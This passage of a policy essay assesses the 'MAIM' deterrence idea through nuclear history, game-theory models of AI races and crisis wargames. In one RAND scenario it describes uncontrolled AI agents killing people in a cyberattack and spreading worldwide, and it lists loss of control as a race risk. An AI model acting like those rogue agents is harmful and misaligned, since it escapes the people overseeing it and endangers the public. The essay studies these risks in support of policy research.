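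No country would run these risks to stop a rival from gaining a modest advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would keep any advantage from AI modest. A nuclear power can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea, with a tiny economy, is fairly safe from invasion by much stronger countries. AI would change this only if it made possible either a nearly perfect defense against nuclear attack or a strike that disarms a nuclear rival.

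Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a reliable defense against nuclear weapons is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. If a defense made missiles unreliable, a state might smuggle bombs into its rival's territory instead. Fearon also expects brilliant designs to take time to become weapons, because people have to build the factories and armies have to learn to use the weapons.

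Slow construction can hurt the defender too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines was begun in 2020 and is not due until 2031. If AI greatly sped up science, an adversary might find new weaknesses faster than the United States could fix them.

Fearon's argument still seems stronger where the attacker needs new hardware, because the attacker must also wait for its factories, and decoys can be made in less than eleven years. The argument is less secure for attacks that rely mostly on software. Fearon accepts that a very capable AI might disable a rival's command systems, but expects the effect to be temporary unless a physical attack followed. Fearon also admits to having no answer if AI could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, but regards such powers as fanciful.

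Others doubt that one country would get far enough ahead to try. Wildeford and Delaney argue that progress may come without a sudden jump and that China could probably steal an American model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, much earlier in some fields than in others. A July 2026 RAND paper adds that countries that aren't first to develop advanced AI could still overtake the leader later if they cope better with accidents and disruption.

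Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once automated research has widened a small gap, the danger comes more from how fast the leader could produce new weapons than from any single weapon. The present three-month gap can't settle this, because it compares models released while people still direct the research. It does show that no country has opened a large lead under those conditions. The evidence gives little reason to expect that a lead of a few months would let one nuclear power subdue another, but we can infer much less from it about a lead that grows during full automation.

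Frelinger and Mueller (2026) write in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that MAIM only needs leaders to believe that advanced AI can bring dominance, and that the same belief drives the race. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. If Fearon persuaded both Washington and Beijing, they would have little reason to race or to resort to sabotage.

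Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees the danger instead in the long period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She concludes that a faster race, with a moderate amount of openness, might be safer than a slow one. This is a problem for MAIM, because the several years it is meant to gain would fall in this period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage gives the opposite advice, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. Kreps also expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps's argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed, since a fast race in secret would leave governments just as unsure of their rivals' progress and give them less time to think.

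### What does China expect?

MAIM requires Beijing to fear American superintelligence enough to act, and so far there is little public sign of such fear. According to Mazarr, most reports indicate that Chinese officials don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They see the competition as gradual, and consider using AI in the economy as important as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

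Most of this comes from analysts outside China. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the Chinese scholar Xiao describes American policy as an explicit attempt at "winning the AI race" and lists accompanying measures such as export controls, investment screening and blacklists of Chinese companies. These are complaints about present restrictions rather than fears of a future monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja say it is safest to assume that Chinese analysts understand the stakes as well as American ones do. That assumption is sensible for a military planner, but it isn't evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

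Mueller suggests in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that China may prefer to be a "fast follower," letting Americans do the pioneering work and then making better use of the results. A government with that plan would want to spy on American labs but would have good reason not to sabotage them, because that would wreck the research it hoped to copy. Its attitude could change quickly if it found it could no longer keep up, perhaps because it lacked the chips to run the models it had stolen.

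### Bigger data centers and more secretive research

Arnold's objection should weaken in one respect as AI projects grow, because larger projects are harder to hide. But growth helps a saboteur only if the computing power stays concentrated. A country that spreads it across hundreds of large sites is harder to stop, even though it is easier to watch. Attacks also become more dangerous as the economy and the armed forces come to depend on the same sites, since the victim may see an attack on an AI project as an attack on the whole country.

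Automation makes the other problems worse. A lab that needs fewer researchers has fewer people whom a foreign government can recruit, and it can run a secret project without a sudden disappearance of scientists to give it away. If the lab uses chips it already has, satellite images will show no new construction. Rivals would also have less time to respond in small steps.

Rivals now estimate the gap between them largely from models that anyone can test. They would lose this source of information too if companies kept their best models for internal use. If the published lead were three months, the real one might be much longer, or there might be none. Spies could still find out, but China's advantage in espionage would make the threat of sabotage greater for American developers than for Chinese ones. Washington would have to guess the size of the gap when a wrong guess would do the most harm.

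## What does the history of sabotage and preventive strikes show?

There is no public record of one government sabotaging another's frontier AI project, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. An attack can delay an existing program, and fear of an attack, which MAIM mainly relies on, can keep a state from starting one. These effects need separate evidence, because when a state gives up out of fear, there is no attack to study.

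### Osirak and al-Kibar

On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor in Iraq, before it started up. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later said the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991, and several senior American officials have credited the raid for this.

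*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) argues that Israel gained very little time by bombing Iraq's Osiraq reactor. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about five kilograms of plutonium, and estimates of how much the reactor could make in a year ranged from one kilogram (the CIA) to eight (Israel). French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if they saw Iraq making plutonium. Iraqi scientists also still hadn't solved several bomb-design problems by 1991, so Iraq would probably have had no bomb by then even without the raid.

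Saddam Hussein responded by freeing a leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and telling him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are uncertain because former insiders contradict one another, and one defector called the most detailed witness a "professional liar." Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone, but it secretly worked on enriching uranium. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

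Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, a later history that draws on new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. It describes Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized," in a passage quoted by USC Dornsife. Reiter, by contrast, says Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Whoever is right, Iraq replaced the reactor Israel destroyed, which inspectors could monitor, with a program hidden from them.

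Israel had more success with its other raid, in September 2007, when it bombed a reactor that North Korea was helping to build at al-Kibar in Syria. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. No replacement has been found since, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

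### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is closer to the covert sabotage on MAIM's escalation ladder. It came to light in 2010 after damaging centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Outside analysts think it broke about 1,000 of them. Iran replaced the machines, and estimates of the delay to its enrichment program range from almost nothing to about two years.

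Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to find enough experts to run them. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to ease the shortage of experts, so Stuxnet may be a poor guide to how much damage a similar operation could do now.

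### The strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities during a 12-day campaign. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It later let inspectors into most of the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, and in February 2026 it told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable," according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). At the end of that month the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, although his administration says the strikes eight months earlier destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities.

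The physical damage has lasted and has set the plants back substantially. On October 27, 2026, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged facilities in the sixteen months since June 2025 (Bloomberg, *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites*, 2026).

But the IAEA can no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Satellite images taken before the second war showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored enriched uranium. In November the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about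 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that the efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its nuclear program had not succeeded so far. That seems right about the negotiations. The destruction is harder to judge, because nobody outside Iran can say whether Iran's uranium is usable or whether the country has equipment elsewhere to enrich it. The attacks could therefore have delayed an Iranian bomb by months or by many years.

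MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. It may, but attacks in Iraq and Iran left inspectors knowing less than before.

### What the systematic studies found

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, analyzed 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They concluded that peacetime attacks had delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi facilities escaped attack because the United States didn't know they existed.

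Fuhrmann and Kreps looked for every attack on nuclear facilities since 1941 and every known case in which a government seriously considered attacking but held back. By the count in their 2012 paper, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, only two of the attacks came in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. The more encouraging finding therefore rests on two cases, and scholars still disagree about one of them.

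Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that caused delays came well before the target was close to a bomb. Attacks that early have the least support under international law. If the same is true of AI, Abecassis is right that a redline at fully automated AI research comes too late, but a government that acted earlier would have a weaker case for sabotage.

A government's response to an attack may also depend on how advanced its program is. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that a state with a small program may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, has more invested, and may hurry to get the weapon. This is a hypothesis drawn from very few cases, but the leading American and Chinese AI developers resemble the advanced programs more than the small ones.

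All of these findings are subject to a selection effect, because governments choose whom to attack. Fearon (2002) explains that this problem can arise whenever the people whose choices create a historical case also influence its outcome. If governments mostly bomb programs that look easy to cripple, the average delay in past cases will be longer than the delay they could expect from attacking a difficult target. Researchers must also guess how quickly a program would have advanced without an attack, and most of the argument over Osirak is about this question.

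Events in Iran have since tested some of this work. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had a history of open war with it. They also thought Iran had the skilled people to rebuild fairly quickly. Both countries have now attacked, and Iran has not visibly rebuilt. Fuhrmann and Kreps were more accurate in warning that Iran had spread its program over many sites and might have unknown ones.

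### Does the prospect of an attack deter?

The history of nuclear weapons offers some evidence that the threat of attack can deter states, mostly weak ones, from building them. Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that attacking a rival's program makes sense if the attack would harm the attacker less than living with the rival's bomb. When that is true, the threat is credible even if nobody states it, and the rival may give up its program.

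A weak state without a protector should rarely get the bomb, however badly it wants one, because a stronger state can attack it with relatively small losses. Debs and Monteiro say this is what happened. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, while more than a dozen others had programs with a military side but stopped before building a weapon. Fear of attack helps explain why some stopped, though others had allies to protect them or came to feel safer. Powerful states seldom face a credible threat of attack, because an attacker would lose too much.

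President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending in saboteurs to keep China from getting nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Under President Johnson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied military options that included nuclear weapons, and the CIA planned covert action against the test site. The national security advisor, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it wasn't interested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

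The United States also knew too little about China's program. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, a secret American intelligence estimate from July 1963, stated that the gaps in information were too large to judge how far the program had got. The United States did not attack, in part because officials thought the military costs were too high, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Of all the cases, this is the most like MAIM, because a superpower greatly feared what a large rival was building and had several ways to attack it.

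*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a statistical study of attacks and near-attacks from 1941 to 2000, is more favorable to MAIM. Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation deters attackers. States attack when they believe the other side might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive, and they will accept substantial harm to themselves to prevent this. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence would end its independence might also attack.

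This pattern has exceptions besides China. In the 1980s Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann says India held back partly because its officials feared international condemnation. He also points out that every non-nuclear state whose facilities came under attack was undemocratic, even though several democracies built or considered building the bomb. MAIM requires China to threaten projects in the United States, a nuclear-armed democracy, and none of these cases is a precedent for that.

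*Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, in Chicago Policy Review, describes a formal model in which better means of finding and destroying hidden facilities may discourage a state from starting a nuclear program, but also make attacks easier and so more tempting. An attack can also make a state's leader want a bomb more, as the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor did with Saddam. Iran may have held off rebuilding because Trump has repeatedly said he is weighing new strikes, but it may instead lack the means to rebuild in the middle of a war, or be working somewhere else.

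### Attacks on data centers

Data centers have now been attacked in a war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a drone that struck nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes structural damage, power failures and water damage from the firefighting. Iran said it had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers support its enemies' military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS to run a version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected it.

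Within two days, AWS had fully restored three services, but more than a dozen remained disrupted, according to Moho Amer's *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The company expected a full recovery to take much longer because of the physical damage, Bloomberg reported in *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again later that month, and AWS helped customers move their work to other parts of the world, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026).

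The attacks support MAIM's premise that data centers are easy to damage. Even a country much weaker than the United States could knock an American company's data centers offline with drones. They are weaker evidence of whether a strike would stop an AI project, because many cloud customers can move to another region in hours or days, while a developer training a frontier model would need to find a very large number of suitable chips elsewhere. The attacks also don't show whether bombing a data center would start a war, because Iran and the United States were already at war.

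### From reactors to AI projects

In nearly all the successful attacks on nuclear programs, a strong state hit a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons and could do little to retaliate. Governments have also considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals. Some American officials wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they missed by a wide margin.

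A country's nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on it. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan, and the conflict ended within days. But India was not trying to destroy Pakistan's nuclear program, and Pakistan might have reacted very differently if it had been. If the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, each would be threatening something the other considered vital to its future, so the Indian strikes are weak evidence that such sabotage would stay limited.

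The nuclear cases also suggest that damage lasts longer when the target depends on foreign suppliers to rebuild. Iraq could not replace Osirak because France refused to rebuild it, and Syria depended on North Korea. The nearest equivalent in AI is the supply of advanced chips. If a saboteur's allies control that supply, a wrecked data center may stay wrecked for a long time, whereas a developer that can order new chips only has to wait for delivery. The United States and its partners therefore have a much better chance of doing lasting damage to a Chinese project than China has of doing the same to an American one.

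## What do game theory and crisis exercises predict?

There is no historical example of a race to superintelligence, so researchers have looked for evidence beyond the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to work out what a self-interested government would do. Others run exercises in which officials and experts play governments in an invented crisis.

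### A race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduce the race to a single decision. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that pays less attention to risk, and neither knows what the other has chosen. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Four quantities describe the stakes:

- *A* is the value of getting AGI first.
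- *B* is the value of coming second, which is above zero because the loser can adopt the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats one that accelerates. It is less than one half. Countries moving at the same pace have equal chances.
- *c* is the cost of the extra danger if at least one country accelerates, including loss of control, misuse and war. Both countries bear this cost in full, whoever wins.

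The danger may never turn into a disaster, so *c* is best read as an average. A 10 percent chance of losing 100 in a disaster gives a *c* of 10.

The table shows what a country can expect from each combination of choices. The last two columns use the made-up values *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2.

| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If *c* = 10 | If *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 60 | 60 |
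| Accelerates | Holds back | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 74 | 44 |
| Holds back | Accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 26 | −4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 50 | 20 |

Consider a country whose rival is holding back. Accelerating pays if

(1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* > 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*,

which simplifies to

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the gain from racing, *G*. It equals the extra chance of winning multiplied by the difference in value between winning and losing. In the example, *G* is 0.3 × 80, or 24.

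If the rival is racing, the country will bear *c* whatever it does, so *c* doesn't affect the comparison and racing is better by the full 24. A country that is sure its rival is racing therefore does better to race too, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

With *c* at 10, accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries accelerate and get 50 each, though they would have got 60 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but, when both do, end up worse off than if both had kept silent. With *c* at 40, neither country gains by switching alone. If both are holding back, a country that accelerates gets 44 instead of 60, and if both are accelerating, a country that holds back gets −4. This is a coordination game. The prisoner's dilemma turns into one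 when *c* rises above *G*, here 24.

In the coordination game, a country should hold back only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it should hold back when *q* is greater than *G*/*c*. It therefore has to be more than 60 percent confident when *c* is 40, but only more than 10 percent confident when *c* is 240. When *c* is 10, even certainty would not be enough. Abraham and colleagues don't calculate this threshold, but it helps explain why they think cooperation requires ways to verify what the other side is doing.

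Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a ten percent risk of catastrophe to avoid losing. With *x* at 0.2 and a rival that is holding back, that gamble makes sense unless the harm from the catastrophe would be more than three times the difference in value between winning and losing. A leader who thinks that losing to the rival would be as bad as human extinction would still race, even though extinction would seem to exceed that threshold easily. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would keep any advantage modest, losing is almost as good as winning (*B* is close to *A*), and much smaller dangers should stop the race. For example, raising *B* from 20 to 80 cuts *G* to 6, and then even a *c* of 10 produces a coordination game.

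The model treats the two countries as identical, which the United States and China are not. *B* may be especially high for a country that expects to copy its rival's work and put it to better use, as Mueller suspects China does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the countries different starting positions and calculates how high the costs must be before pausing is in each one's interest. The leading country may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind has more reason to cut corners to catch up. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that governments may disagree about the risks, that speed may not add to the danger, and that companies and other countries are also in the race.

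### How much time is left

Governments can change course as AI improves, so Abraham and colleagues also model the race as a game with many rounds. In each round, there is some chance that AGI arrives and the game ends; otherwise, the countries choose again.

Repeating the game doesn't help countries hold back if everyone knows which round is the last. Neither country has anything to lose by racing in the last round, so both will race. That leaves them no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. With no fixed end, the countries can follow a "grim trigger" rule, under which both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good.

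In the earlier example, *c* is 10 and a single decision would lead both countries to race. If ordinary AI products also earn the same at either pace, a country that cheats under the grim trigger gains only a one-round head start. That head start is worth *rG*, where *r* is the chance of AGI in any round. But the country also loses *c*, because the dangerous race then continues until somebody wins. Cooperation therefore lasts if *c* is greater than *rG*. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, *rG* is 2.4 and cooperation lasts, but with a 50 percent chance it is 12 and cooperation collapses.

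Slow detection has a similar effect. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cooperation in this example survives as long as the other side notices cheating within five rounds, but cheating becomes the better strategy if noticing takes six. So an agreement would be hardest to keep when officials think AGI is close, which is also when inspectors would have the least time to find a violation. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 may already be leading governments to think AGI is close.

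Abraham and colleagues add that cooperation is easier if careful development earns more than racing while the countries wait. Governments could influence these earnings directly, for instance by buying only from careful developers.

### When the countries can sabotage each other

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China choosing whether to cooperate or sabotage each other. If they choose only once, both would have the highest economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Mutual sabotage is therefore the equilibrium, meaning that neither country gains by changing its choice alone.

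That result fits MAIM's claim that superpowers will want to sabotage each other, but it counts against MAIM as a form of deterrence, because in Root's one-shot game both countries carry out the attacks.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, repeated decisions and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Repetition helped in the model by Abraham and colleagues, but both results are consistent with game theory, since repeated play makes cooperation possible but not certain. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, AI that doesn't follow its developers' intentions, and the spread of dangerous systems. Even then, the cooperation supports nonproliferation, which is much narrower than an agreement to stop racing.

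*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about shared danger. It begins with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage if it fails and *I* is the cost of acting. Let *π* be one half and *I* be 10. If *D* is 100, the prize must be worth more than 120, and if *D* is 1,000, more than 1,020. Fear of retaliation makes each side more cautious. In the paper's model of an AGI race, by contrast, the size of the disaster has no effect on when a country deploys AGI, because waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster.

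The disagreement is about whether a country's restraint makes anyone safer. It does if the rival also holds back, as it may in the coordination game. If the rival will go ahead regardless, a worse disaster gives a country no extra reason to stop in both models.

The threat of sabotage could give a country such a reason, because it can avoid sabotage by holding back. Abraham and colleagues leave sabotage out of their model, but it is simple to add. Suppose a country that accelerates expects to lose *s* to saboteurs. If *s* is greater than *G*, the country should hold back whatever its rival does. In the original example, *s* must be more than 24, which is nearly a third of the difference between winning and losing.

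But saboteurs sometimes attack harmless projects by mistake, and a country that expects this has less reason not to race. Suppose rivals would sabotage 80 percent of racing projects and 30 percent of harmless ones. Racing then raises the chance of sabotage by only 50 percentage points, so the loss from each attack would have to exceed 48 to have the same deterrent effect. Arnold worries that analysts will mistake an ordinary cloud service for a bid for superintelligence. Such mistakes would weaken deterrence as well as cause needless attacks.

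### When knowing more makes a race worse

Much of this work goes back to a model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can finish sooner by skimping on safety. In the model, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

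In *Racing to the precipice*, the risk goes up as the teams learn more about each other. This could happen when two teams are close, because a team that learns it is slightly behind also learns that a small sacrifice of safety could put it ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later compared races in which nobody knows how capable the teams are, each team knows only about itself, or everyone knows about everyone.

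These models concern knowledge of a rival's capabilities. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries instead need to know how a rival is behaving, and that knowledge makes cooperation easier. An inspection that confirmed people were still directing a lab's research, without revealing how capable its AI models were, would avoid some of the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

Nobody has measured *A*, *B* or *c*, so a modeler can get either a race or a truce by choosing their values. The formulas can still show which beliefs would justify racing. The exercises can provide evidence about whether officials hold those beliefs.

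### Advising the president

RAND has built a series of two-hour exercises called Day After AGI. Ten to sixteen people, who need no preparation, usually play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They respond to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then to a second round of news that generally makes it worse. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Girven says the goal is to prepare for a crisis rather than predict one.

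The scenario closest to MAIM is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players learn that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to develop AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that the players' advice depended on what they feared most. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage took aggressive options more seriously, even when these could destabilize relations with China.

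The players disagreed about how long the government had to respond, partly because they disagreed about what AGI was. The players most convinced of the danger also wanted the fewest checks on their decision, because the aggressive options would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

These are roughly the beliefs that matter in the formal models, and people with policy experience argue in the same terms. But the scenario encourages this by opening with a rival's enormous program and a 12-month deadline. Players who started with a slow, uncertain technology might have talked much less about who would be first.

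Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, shows how much can depend on identifying an attacker. A cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents did it and are spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that began in spring 2025.

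Players who thought China was behind the attack considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or preempt further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, players wanted to work with China quickly to secure computer networks. The government could not do both. Players also favored a more aggressive response because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming.

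This exercise is a problem for Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution. Not knowing who was responsible pushed players toward blaming a country or preparing for the next attack, when they might have needed that country's help. Covert sabotage of an AI project would probably kill nobody, so the reaction might be milder. But the players got a clear answer after a week, and a real government might not.

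The largest published set of RAND runs concerns biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether AI had made biological threats somewhat worse or changed them completely, whether to restrict AI models or target particular groups, and where the thresholds for deterrence and escalation should lie. Their highest priority was better surveillance and early warning of outbreaks, which would help no matter who was responsible and whether or not deterrence worked.

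### Playing out the whole race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game that simulates an AI race over several years. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. They negotiate, invest in research and take actions they can keep secret, while a facilitator decides the results, sometimes with dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

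In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying the most advanced AI. The attackers tended to feel justified because, without an agreement protecting their country's independence, they saw a rival's success as a threat to their country's existence. MAIM predicts such attacks, but in these games the expectation of an attack had not stopped the leader from racing. The attack often came in the last stage, when cyberattacks could lead to military conflict and in a few games to nuclear weapons, and military conflict never improved the outcome.

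Teams often lied about what they were doing, and stole models or research secrets. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly, and when one did, somebody usually broke it. Companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, then cut corners near the end. The facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI an explicit chance to wait, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to accept.

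That last finding is striking because most games included people who worked on AI or AI policy or were training to, and facilitators recruited mainly from people interested in AI risk. If such players won't delay, executives who answer to shareholders may be even less likely to. But the players were acting as companies and governments, and some may have done what they expected a reckless company to do, regardless of what they would have chosen themselves.

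The way the game was run may also explain why teams broke agreements. When teams made a treaty, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if they had put little work into verification. Players also knew that the game would end soon. As in the final round of a repeated game, they had little left to lose by cheating, and they would not have to live with the consequences.

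Outcomes were better when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years of game time and signed agreements with strong verification. Some teams paused development before the most advanced stage, which also helped. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to regard guarantees of each state's autonomy as often necessary for a good outcome. In the formal model, such a guarantee makes losing less terrible, which raises *B* and so reduces the gain from racing.

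In the games, building up conventional military power was also less destabilizing than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams could build cyber power in secret. MAIM's proponents recommend better cyberattacks so that states will rely less on missiles, but hidden cyber capabilities made it hard for rivals in the games to judge their relative strength.

The three people who facilitated the games also helped design the game and write the paper. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied partly on memory, so the paper says "quite a few" instead of giving a number. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, although they later found the pace surprisingly accurate. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that only one country gets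 there. How often several teams reach it together depends heavily on the rules of the game.

### Red Kraken

On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise in which members of two House committees played the American side of a 2027 crisis over Taiwan. They played against a custom AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the agent.

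Each side had a limited number of tokens to place on ten targets, from ports and railways to the AI systems that manage freight. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than the other side did. The Americans spread their defenses widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. When the Americans protected the main transport hubs, the agent kept attacking ports and began attacking logistics software too. In the last move, it attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, corrupting the information people used to make decisions.

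The agent was trying to delay American forces rather than destroy anything permanently, which supports Mueller's view that limited sabotage can be worth doing even if it isn't decisive. A delay of a few days matters a great deal to an army on its way to Taiwan, but much less to an AI project that takes years. The design also favored the agent, which could respond to the Americans' choices and look for whatever they had left exposed.

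### Who plays China?

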